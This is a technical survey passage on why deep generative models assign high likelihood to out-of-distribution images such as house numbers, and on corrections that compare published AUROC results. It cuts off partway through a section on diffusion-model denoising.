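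Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose the data are strings of 100 zeros and ones, and each position is a one with probability 0.75. The string of 100 ones is outside the typical set, whose members have about 75 ones. But it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones. Swapping one of those strings for the string of all ones gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. So the typical set can't be the right boundary just because it is small and holds nearly all the probability.

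Typicality also fails when OOD inputs get ordinary scores. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that a low entropy and a large divergence can offset each other, giving very different data the same average log-likelihood as the ID data. The Gaussian example proves that high density and negligible probability can occur together, but not that house numbers have a high density under the distribution that CIFAR-10 came from.

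### Local pixel statistics

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what a flow's coupling layers learn. In the version it describes, each layer copies some pixels and uses them to predict the others, which it shifts and then stretches. Stretching raises the likelihood only if the shift cancels most of a pixel's value, because otherwise the result lands too far from the centre of the Gaussian. If the layer predicts a pixel to within 0.01, it can stretch the remainder a hundredfold and gain ln 100 = 4.6 nats. If it is off by 0.1, it can stretch the remainder only tenfold, for a gain of 2.3 nats.

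A flow therefore gives high likelihood to any image whose hidden pixels are easy to predict. Real NVP's checkerboard pattern leaves all of a hidden pixel's neighbours visible, and copying them predicts the pixel well in almost any smooth image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothes also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The stretching was strongest in backgrounds and large patches of one colour, and plain images have more of these areas.

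They then hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, so that a layer could not copy from neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but it encoded the top half in the bottom half. The next layer could then reconstruct the top half of a digit almost perfectly, although it had been trained only on clothes. The layers had learned to pass information to one another, which also works on images of any kind.

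If this account is right, making the tricks harder should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two ways of doing so:

- They arranged the masks so that information about one part of the image had to pass through three layers before the flow could use it to predict that part. Clothes then got a higher likelihood than digits on average. Celebrity faces came out about level with house numbers, but still slightly below them.
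- They forced the networks inside the coupling layers to pass everything through a narrow bottleneck. As they narrowed it, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothes stayed the same. Faces again improved relative to house numbers but remained slightly behind.

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*. According to Zhang and colleagues, Schirrmeister's team replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the problematic pairs of datasets even though the likelihoods got worse.

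Maximum-likelihood training does not prevent these behaviors. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any density p and any finite set of OOD images, another density agrees with p on every training image and is as high as you like on the OOD images. The construction keeps p in tiny balls around the training images and moves all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the OOD ones. Both densities have the same training loss, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which kind of solution the network finds.

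Their experiments cover only flows with coupling layers, but PixelCNN and flow-matching models show the same paradox. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones, so smooth images are probably easy for it for the same reason. Nobody has traced the mechanism in flow matching in this way, but its AUROCs are so close to Glow's that checkerboard masks can hardly be the whole cause of the paradox.

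### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are wrong to give house numbers a high density. They say the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, no matter how many samples you drew. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one as out-of-distribution.

A model can fit its test data and generate good images yet still give OOD inputs a higher likelihood than ID inputs, because the error required can be small, as their example shows. Suppose P is uniform over a million possible inputs, and Q is uniform over 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of its probability from P's inputs to Q's, each OOD input gets a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than each ID input now has. The model's average log-likelihood on ID data falls by 0.01 nats. If Q covers only 100 inputs, moving 0.01% is enough, and the log-likelihood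 falls by 0.0001 nats.

To score OOD images as highly as ID images, a model has to misplace a share of its probability equal to the size of the OOD group divided by the size of the ID group. For uniform distributions that ratio is e^−(H(P)−H(Q)), where P is the ID distribution and Q the OOD one, so the share shrinks as the entropy gap grows. If the ID images had one bit per dimension more entropy than the OOD images, a model of images the size of CIFAR-10's would need to misplace only about 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its probability. Test-set likelihood would not reveal such an error, and no house numbers would appear among the generated images. Maximum likelihood also penalizes a model heavily for giving too little density to real data, but barely for putting a little probability where there is no data.

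Existing networks can avoid the error. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images and lower that of MNIST images. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST test images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Kirichenko and colleagues had done the same with flows. Both groups trained on the OOD data, so their results don't show how to find such a solution without knowing that data in advance.

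Zhang and colleagues also object to typical sets on the grounds that if house numbers can occur under P, no test can separate the two datasets perfectly. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the unavoidable error could be far too small to notice.

Zhang and colleagues also show that when distributions overlap, a worse model can be a better detector. They treated a published Glow model as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45 for the original, but it was better at distinguishing them from photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96. They consider this an awkward consequence of assuming overlap.

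### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can put a high density on OOD data without ever generating them. Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component has a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread of ε in the third, so it looks like a sheet. The OOD component has a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it looks like a thread, and its weight in the mixture is only δ. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

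p(OOD centre) / p(ID centre) ≈ δσ/ε

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, but the thread's centre is ten times as dense as the sheet's. Each additional direction in which the OOD data are thin multiplies this ratio by σ/ε. If σ/ε is 10 and the OOD data have 100 fewer dimensions than the ID data, δ can be as small as 10⁻⁹⁹ and the OOD centre will still be ten times as dense as the ID centre.

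This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the OOD data have more dimensions than the ID data, they take up more volume, so a high density there would add up to a large probability. The model would then generate such images, but it doesn't generate them.

To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension around each image, which is the number of directions in which the model's density extends. For a flow, they counted the directions in which the map from the Gaussian to the image stretches by more than a set threshold. In a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods but lower dimensions than clothes, as predicted. But the method itself produces some of this agreement, because the flow's likelihood depends partly on the same stretching factors, and small factors raise it. The absolute estimates are also uncertain,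 because their estimator for diffusion models gives very different values for images than established estimators do.

The geometric argument explains how a model can have a sharp density peak on simple images while placing almost no probability mass there, but not why the peak falls on house numbers in particular. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues turn to the work on local pixel statistics. A flow that learns to predict pixels from their neighbours will assign higher density to smooth images in general, including ones it was not trained on.

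### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible, because variance, entropy and intrinsic dimension all measure how much space a dataset occupies. Shrinking a Gaussian in one direction lowers its variance and entropy, and shrinking it until it has almost no width in that direction effectively removes a dimension. The explanation based on local pixel statistics describes how a network comes to assign high likelihood to data that occupy little space.

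The explanations disagree about the true density of house numbers under the distribution behind CIFAR-10. In the typical-set account it is high, so even a perfect model would fail to detect them. Zhang et al. and Kamkari et al. take it to be zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive their formula for distributions that cover the same inputs, but concede that if the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions don't overlap, KL(Q‖p) is infinite for a perfect model and the paradox disappears. Since real models do show the paradox, they accept that poor fit may be part of the cause.

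Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap, because the density is then positive everywhere. This is correct, but noise alone can't give a house number a high density. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least ten levels in each of its 3,072 values. The log-density of the Gaussian around the nearest photograph is then at least 3,072 × 10²/2 = 153,600 nats lower at the house number than at the Gaussian's centre. Glow gives house numbers an advantage of only about 2,290 nats.

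Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor fit is the cause, because their models gave OOD images higher likelihoods than they gave their own samples. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so this rules out a general failure to match the training images. But their explanation also requires the model to be wrong in a region of tiny volume, which is the kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe. The two groups differ here mostly over what counts as poor fit.

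Estimation error seems the most plausible explanation for the house numbers. Because these low-entropy images occupy a small region, a model can give them high density by misplacing very little probability mass. Zhang and colleagues admit, however, that nobody can test whether the distributions overlap. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, flows of various sizes trained on celebrity faces did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 better as their likelihoods improved. Estimation error could still be the cause, because an error in such a small region would barely affect the likelihood.

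Estimation error is a poor explanation for high likelihoods under many covariate shifts, because the shifted inputs overlap with the training distribution. CIFAR-10 could easily contain a foggy photograph with low contrast. If a camera fails and every image arrives with low contrast, each one is still a possible photograph, and a perfect model might well give it a higher likelihood than average. Similarly, even the exact density fails to flag the sensor with too little variation.

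### Limits that hold even for a perfect model

A density depends on the coordinates in which you record the data. As in a normalizing flow, stretching the space around an input lowers its density by the same factor. Switching the temperature sensor from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. But suppose the sensor instead reports each reading as a percentile, the share of normal readings below it. A reading of 27 degrees becomes 0.9998. Normal readings are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere in that range and no threshold on it can flag anything. No information has been lost, since you can convert every percentile back into degrees.

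Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost complete. By changing a single coordinate, you can give every point any density you choose above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, you can swap the densities of one normal point and one anomaly without changing the distribution as a whole. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. If you describe the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian by direction and distance from the origin, the density over distance peaks at about 55, where the samples are.

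Their pixel example uses ordinary colour coordinates. Nearly all of an image's 15,625 pixels are dark shades that fill a cube ten levels wide in each of the three colours. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and the white pixels fall within a cube only one level wide. They are a thousand times rarer than the dark pixels but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so their density is the same. A perfect density model would therefore pass the white pixels and flag a barely visible shade of dark grey.

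The coordinate argument shows that density alone can't define an anomaly, but it doesn't explain why models trained on ordinary pixels fail in one particular direction. It also doesn't apply directly to models such as PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still show the paradox. Zhang and colleagues add that no change of coordinates can raise a density of zero. If the OOD data really lie outside the ID distribution, a perfect model detects them in any coordinates.

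Flagging low density also amounts to an assumption about what the OOD data look like. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for telling P from a known alternative Q is to flag inputs for which P(x)/Q(x) is low. If Q is uniform in the chosen coordinates, Q(x) is constant and the ratio ranks inputs as P(x) does, so flagging low density is the best test. For other alternatives, it is the best only if the ratio still ranks inputs in the same order as P(x), as when P is a Gaussian and Q is a wider Gaussian with the same centre.

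Flagging low density is ideal for detecting anomalies drawn from a uniform distribution. For images, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces static, so the method suits random noise, which Glow does catch, but has no such guarantee for images of house numbers. A change of coordinates changes which distribution is uniform, so Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios of two densities, which stay the same in any coordinates but require an explicit guess about the anomalies.

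Without such a guess, no detector that scores inputs one at a time can reliably detect every kind of OOD input. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score, even one that uses the true density, there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than chance. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are distributed symmetrically around 20 degrees, and a fault turns every reading below 20 into one equally far above it. The faulty readings are abnormal as a group, since none is below 20, but their log-likelihoods have the same distribution as before, so the AUROC is 0.5. The theorem applies equally to classifier scores, so it doesn't favor either kind of detector. A claim to detect OOD inputs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kinds.

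*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* puts the same difficulty in terms of Bayes' rule. An operator wants to know how probable it is that an input is OOD. If π is the share of OOD inputs, the odds are

p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = π/(1 − π) × p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)

A density model estimates only p(x|ID). Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and the OOD data follow N(2,1). A perfect model of the ID data flags values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of 0.86. But the odds that an input is OOD rise steadily with x, so the best detector flags only high values and reaches 0.92. A density model N(μ,1) approaches the same result as μ goes to minus infinity, even though its fit to the ID data gets arbitrarily bad.

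That absurd model is the better detector only because the OOD data lie to the right. If they followed N(−2,1), its AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. An accurate density is therefore a reasonable choice when you don't know on which side the OOD data will fall, but someone who knows can do better.

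## Correcting the likelihood with a second measurement

A density model estimates how likely an input is under the ID source, but not under other sources. Some corrections make a rough estimate of the likelihood under other sources and divide the ID likelihood by it. Others use a different measurement, such as how far the input's likelihood lies from the typical value for ID data, or how much that likelihood varies across several models.

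### Dividing by a background model

Laboratories that identify bacteria from DNA regularly encounter species that nobody has described. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark for this problem in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The ID data are DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The OOD data come from sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, used to choose settings, and sixty discovered later, used for the final test. Each fragment is a sequence of 250 letters drawn from A, C, G and T.

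An autoregressive network trained on the ID fragments had an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood it assigned to a fragment depended heavily on the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A fragment from an unknown species with the right share could score high without containing any pattern typical of the known species.

Ren and colleagues corrected for this with a second network, the background model p₀.

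score(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model has the same architecture and is trained on the same fragments, but with some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%, randomly swapped for others. The swaps destroy many of the longer patterns but roughly preserve the letter composition. If every input consists of an independent background and foreground, and both networks fit the background equally well, the background cancels and the score measures how much better the first network predicts the foreground than the second does.

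The ratio raised the AUROC on the bacteria to 0.755, while the best classifier-based method in the comparison reached 0.697. It made a much larger difference on images. With clothes as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, the likelihood mostly tracked the number of black pixels, and the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

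The method requires training and running a second model, which roughly doubles the compute. It also assumes that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in their foreground. If only the background changes, as in many covariate shifts, the correction may cancel out that change too.

### Subtracting the length of a compressed file

An ordinary file compressor can replace the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), by Joan Serrà and colleagues, losslessly compresses each image and subtracts the compressed file's length in bits, |C(x)|, from the model's code length.

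score(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − |C(x)|/D

A high score now marks an input as OOD. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, leaving out the file headers, and FLIF almost always compressed best. The correction amounts to a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that encodes an image in |C(x)| bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2^−|C(x)|. It adds almost no computation, but it needs a compressor suited to the data, and many kinds of measurement don't have one.

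The following numbers are invented for illustration. They describe a model trained on photographs, in bits per dimension.

| Image | Under the model | As a PNG file | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog (ID) | 3.4 | 5.6 | −2.2 |
| House number (OOD) | 2.4 | 3.6 | −1.2 |

The house number looks more normal than the dog by 1.0 bit per dimension on raw likelihood, but less normal by the same margin after the correction. This is because the model uses 2.2 fewer bits per dimension than PNG on the dog, which is the kind of image it was trained on, but only 1.2 fewer on the house number.

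The correction works only if the model saves the most bits on ID data, which isn't always the case. *The Signal in the Noise* tested it with PNG and flow-matching models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.105 to 0.782. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.980 to 0.729. With celebrity faces as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, it fell from an already poor 0.179 to 0.077, so the model was saving more bits on house numbers than on faces. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports 0.800 for the same correction on the same pair with ResFlow, another kind of normalizing flow, so a good result with one density model appears to be weak evidence that the correction will work with another.

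### Treating unusually high likelihoods as suspicious

If house numbers score too high, you can flag scores that are too high as well as those that are too low. The typicality test of Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, does this. Let Ĥ be the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, which estimates the entropy. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

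score = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

and a large value marks the whole batch as OOD. The test assumes that the average likelihood of OOD data differs from that of ID data, in either direction. Beyond the likelihoods themselves, it costs almost nothing.

Batches help because averaging reduces the effect of variation between individual inputs. The temperature sensor's fault reduces the standard deviation of its readings from 2 degrees to 1.6. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a typicality test on single readings flags only 1.4% of the faulty ones, because they are less likely than normal readings to be extreme. The same test on batches of 100 readings catches more than 80% of the faulty batches. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would still catch practically none, since the faulty readings have higher likelihoods on average.

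But many operators have to judge inputs one at a time. With M = 1, *The Signal in the Noise* found an AUROC of 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.421 for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and are more concentrated. The test also raises false alarms on ID images. In the SVHN experiment, the images it rated most anomalous were mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs with constant backgrounds.

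Density of states estimation, by Morningstar and colleagues, extends the idea to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts: the log-density of the latent vector (the noise the flow maps the image to) and the log-determinant. The detector fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate q̂ⱼ to the values of each statistic Tⱼ on the training data and adds up the results.

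score(x) = Σⱼ log q̂ⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

A low score marks the input as OOD. The method assumes that an OOD input has at least one statistic whose value is rare among ID inputs. Because the sum treats the statistics as independent, it can miss an input whose values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination. Computing a flow's likelihood already produces the extra statistics. The gain over typicality was small on whole datasets, with an AUROC of 0.802 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.432 against faces. It was larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the AUROC averaged 0.78 over 19 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood.

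### Disagreement between models, and regret

Models trained from different random starting weights should assign similar likelihoods to familiar inputs, but may assign different ones to unfamiliar inputs. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), by Choi, Jang and Alemi, uses this to score inputs with the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, which comes from statistics.

score(x) = meanₖ log pₖ(x) − varianceₖ log pₖ(x)

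Here k indexes the models in an ensemble, typically five, and a low score marks the input as OOD. Training and scoring with five models takes five times as much compute as with one.

Results vary widely with the kind of model. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of 0.943 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with five variational autoencoders (VAEs). *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.332 with five flow-matching models, and a drop from 0.980 to 0.745 with the datasets swapped. The flow-matching models' variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped almost completely, perhaps because these models give much more stable likelihoods than Glow, which Choi and colleagues used. On the bacteria, five models reached 0.628, while the likelihood from a single model reached 0.626.

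Likelihood regret needs only one model, a VAE, whose encoder produces good hidden vectors only for inputs like the training data. To measure how much better the encoder's output could have been for a test input, Xiao, Yan and Amit, in *Likelihood Regret*, freeze the decoder, adjust the encoder to suit that input alone, and record the improvement in the ELBO, the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood.

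regret(x) = ELBO(x, best encoder for x) − ELBO(x, trained encoder)

A large regret marks the input as OOD. The AUROC rose from 0.201 to 0.988 for clothes against digits, and from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It reached only 0.714 against celebrity faces. The adjustment took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood by importance sampling. Freezing the decoder is essential because a decoder can adapt to almost any single image. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195.

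They describe their score as free of failures, but Li and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 0.349 for it with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data.

Xiao and colleagues also report that other corrections work poorly on VAEs. The ratio to a background model reached an AUROC of only 0.265 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, probably because a VAE compresses the image into a short vector and smooths out the background that the ratio depends on. The PNG correction accepted nearly all random noise, with an AUROC of 0.032, but mixed units may explain that result. No model can encode uniformly random pixels in fewer than 8 bits per value on average, but the paper reports 5.98 for the VAE and gives the units as bits in one place and nats in another. If the figure is in nats, it equals 8.6 bits, and subtracting a file length in bits from 5.98 would make noise look far too normal.

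### Learning from example outliers

A more direct approach is to show the density model some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call this outlier exposure. For density models, they add a penalty unless the log-likelihood of an outlier x′ is at least a margin m below that of an ID example.

loss = −log p(x) + λ · max(0, m − log p(x) + log p(x′))

The weight λ balances the two aims. Each training step has to process outliers as well as ID data, but scoring takes no more compute than before. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits showed that a model can learn this way, but they tested on the same kind of outlier they had trained on.

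The method assumes that the examples resemble the inputs that appear later. An experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that this assumption can fail, although it tested a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell pictures of clothes from randomly perturbed pictures of clothes, then used it to detect handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 0.455, worse than guessing, even though the same kind of perturbed pictures had worked very well for training a background model.

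Ren and colleagues also used known outliers to choose a setting, the share of pixels to perturb. These outliers differed from the final test set, which is fairer than tuning on the test set itself. But before testing on digits, they tuned on notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, and letters look a lot like digits. An operator who doesn't know which outliers will appear can't choose such a similar set. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports 0.851 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN using a background model with a fixed perturbation rate of 20%, compared with the original 0.930. The density models also differ, so tuning may account for only part of the gap.

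### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from the finding that low-entropy data get high likelihoods, and raises the entropy of suspicious inputs before scoring them. If Q is the distribution of the OOD data, P that of the ID data and σ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to the OOD inputs, then ID inputs lead in average log-likelihood by at least

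(D/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p)

which grows with σ. A detector doesn't know which inputs are OOD, so the method, called SPEM, uses a second network to guess. It compares the features of the input with those of all the training images, using a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. If λ is the highest cosine similarity it finds, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) and scores the noisy image with the flow. The added costs are one pass through the ResNet and a search through the stored features.

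The paper tests SPEM and several older corrections on ten dataset pairs with one kind of flow, ResFlow. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column shows the results when the similarity λ is the score, without any density model.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | PNG correction | Typicality | Background ratio | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
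| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
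| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM's results are excellent, but the density model contributes very little to them. The similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs and trails by 0.0003 on the tenth. A variant of SPEM that gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, detects about as well. In that variant, the flow measures only the noise strength, which the ResNet sets.

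The paper argues that the flow does help when the similarity is less informative. It simulates a weak similarity score with an AUROC of 0.76, which SPEM raises to between 0.78 and 0.82. But this experiment uses SVHN as the ID data, where the plain likelihood of the unmodified images already scores above 0.99, so mixing in the weak signal made the detector much worse.

The three older corrections in the table all beat the likelihood on average, and typicality does best, at 0.84 against 0.61, but each does worse than the likelihood on at least half of the pairs. Most of those losses are small, but the PNG correction and the background ratio turn a nearly perfect detector of clothes among digits into one that is worse than guessing. These corrections make the detector better at catching some kinds of OOD data and worse at catching others, so the average depends on which pairs the researchers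 included. The field chose its standard pairs to display the paradox, so averages over them favor corrections that penalize plain images.

Li and colleagues therefore ask that a correction never do worse than the likelihood. Their detector, Resultant, replaces a VAE's standard Gaussian over hidden vectors with a distribution fitted to the encodings of the training data. It also adds a bonus that is largest for images of typical complexity and smaller for plainer or busier ones. Resultant matched or beat the VAE's likelihood on all ten pairs in their main comparison, with an AUROC of 0.945 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The bonus can't help when OOD images are about as complex as ID ones, and with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC on traffic signs was only 0.530.

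### Testing whether the latent noise looks like noise

A flow maps ID images to Gaussian noise, so an image that maps to something else is suspect. Checking only the length of the latent vector can miss such an image. A vector whose values alternate between 1 and −1 has the length expected of Gaussian noise, even though its pattern is obvious. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version of this example.

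*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) treats the 3,072 latent values of a single image as 3,072 draws that should be independent and follow a standard Gaussian. It computes two statistics:

- The Anderson-Darling statistic compares the sorted values with the Gaussian curve and grows when the mean, the spread or the shape is wrong.
- The second statistic splits the latent vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. For independent noise the result is about 1, and repeating patterns push it up.

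The detector converts each statistic to a quantile among held-out ID images and takes the larger quantile, so a clear anomaly in either statistic is enough to flag an image. It doesn't need the likelihood, so it avoids computing the divergence along the flow's path. The AUROCs, using one model per ID dataset, were as follows.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
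|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Unlike the older corrections, this one performs almost as well as the likelihood where the likelihood already works. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over the 19 corruptions and was lowest, at 0.60, on altered contrast. On Gaussian noise it reached 0.91, compared with a perfect score for the likelihood. It also wrongly flags in-distribution photographs with large constant backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn them into proper noise.

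The method comes with a proven limit on false alarms. One half of the calibration images sets the quantiles and the other half sets the threshold. With n calibration images, a target rate α and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

For a 5% target, 95% confidence and the 5,000 images held out in the CIFAR-10 experiment, that comes to about 20%. The guarantee is much looser than the measured rates, which stayed close to the target. Held-out ID data can control the false-alarm rate of any other score in the same way.

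An older experiment raises doubts about what these benchmarks measure. Wang and colleagues fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to the pixels, used it to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones, and tested whether the prediction errors were correlated. This test gave AUROCs of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.67 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, 0.90 for CelebA against CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for CelebA against SVHN. All four are within about 0.01 of the flow-matching results in the table. A linear model does not capture what an image shows, so low-level texture is enough to reach these scores. Wang and colleagues concluded that the field needs harder tests.

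### Testing a batch with a probabilistic circuit

An operator who can wait for many inputs before deciding can detect much smaller shifts. A typicality test reduces each input to one number, the likelihood at the top node of a probabilistic circuit. Bhumika and colleagues (2026) also keep the likelihoods at many nodes inside the circuit, each of which covers some subset of the variables. If L(x) is the vector of these values and μ its average under the model, the score of a batch of T inputs is

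distance = ‖ μ − (1/T) Σ L(xₜ) ‖

A circuit allows exact calculation of μ and of the covariance matrix Σ_L of L(x). The threshold then follows without any held-out data.

threshold = √( Tr(Σ_L)/T + z √(2 Tr(Σ_L²))/T )

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z is 1.645. Calculating the covariance can take a lot of computation for a large circuit, but it happens only once, after training. The method assumes that a shift changes the average likelihood at some node.

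Bhumika and colleagues tested it on five tabular datasets, with one class as the ID data and each remaining class in turn as the OOD data. The table shows how often the detectors flagged OOD batches and real ID batches.

| Batch size | Circuit method, OOD flagged | Circuit method, ID flagged | Typicality, OOD flagged | Typicality, ID flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 35% | 5% |
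| 100 | 99% | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18% | 85% | 75% |

The circuit method is useless for single inputs but very good for batches of 100. False alarms rise with batch size for both detectors because no circuit fits its data perfectly, and a large enough batch reveals the misfit. On batches drawn from the circuit itself, both false-alarm rates stay near 5%. False alarms also rise with the number of variables. For batches of 1,000 handwritten digits, the circuit method's false-alarm rate was 18% at a resolution of 7 by 7 pixels and 82% at the full 28 by 28. An operator who has held-out ID data can lower the rate by setting the threshold on batches of that data, but will then miss shifts no larger than the model's own error.

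## Using a diffusion model's denoising behaviour as the score

A diffusion model learns a distribution by learning to remove noise, so a detector can add noise to an input and measure how the model removes it, instead of computing log p(x) and flagging inputs with low likelihood. Several detectors published since 2023 work this way. They still rely on a model of training data, usually the ID data.

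### How denoising relates to density

Let x be a clean image and x_t = α_t x + β_t ε a noisy version of it, where ε is Gaussian noise. Many clean images could have produced x_t, so a network trained to predict x from x_t with squared error learns to output their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. Tweedie's formula, which Javid and colleagues derive for this setting, expresses that average in terms of p_t, the density of noisy in-distribution images.

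D(x_t) = E[x | x_t] = ( x_t + β_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t) ) / α_t

The denoiser moves the noisy image in the direction that increases the log-density fastest, then rescales the image. Its output depends on the slope of the log-density, not its height, so it can be used without calculating the likelihood.

Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the temperature sensor's normal readings (mean 20 degrees, standard deviation 2) and leave α_t at 1. The noisy readings have a variance of 8, so the gradient at a noisy reading of 26 is −6/8. The denoiser outputs 26 − 4 × 6/8 = 23, halfway back to the mean. Averaged over the noise, the squared difference between a clean reading x and its denoised version is

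error(x) = (x − 20)²/4 + 1

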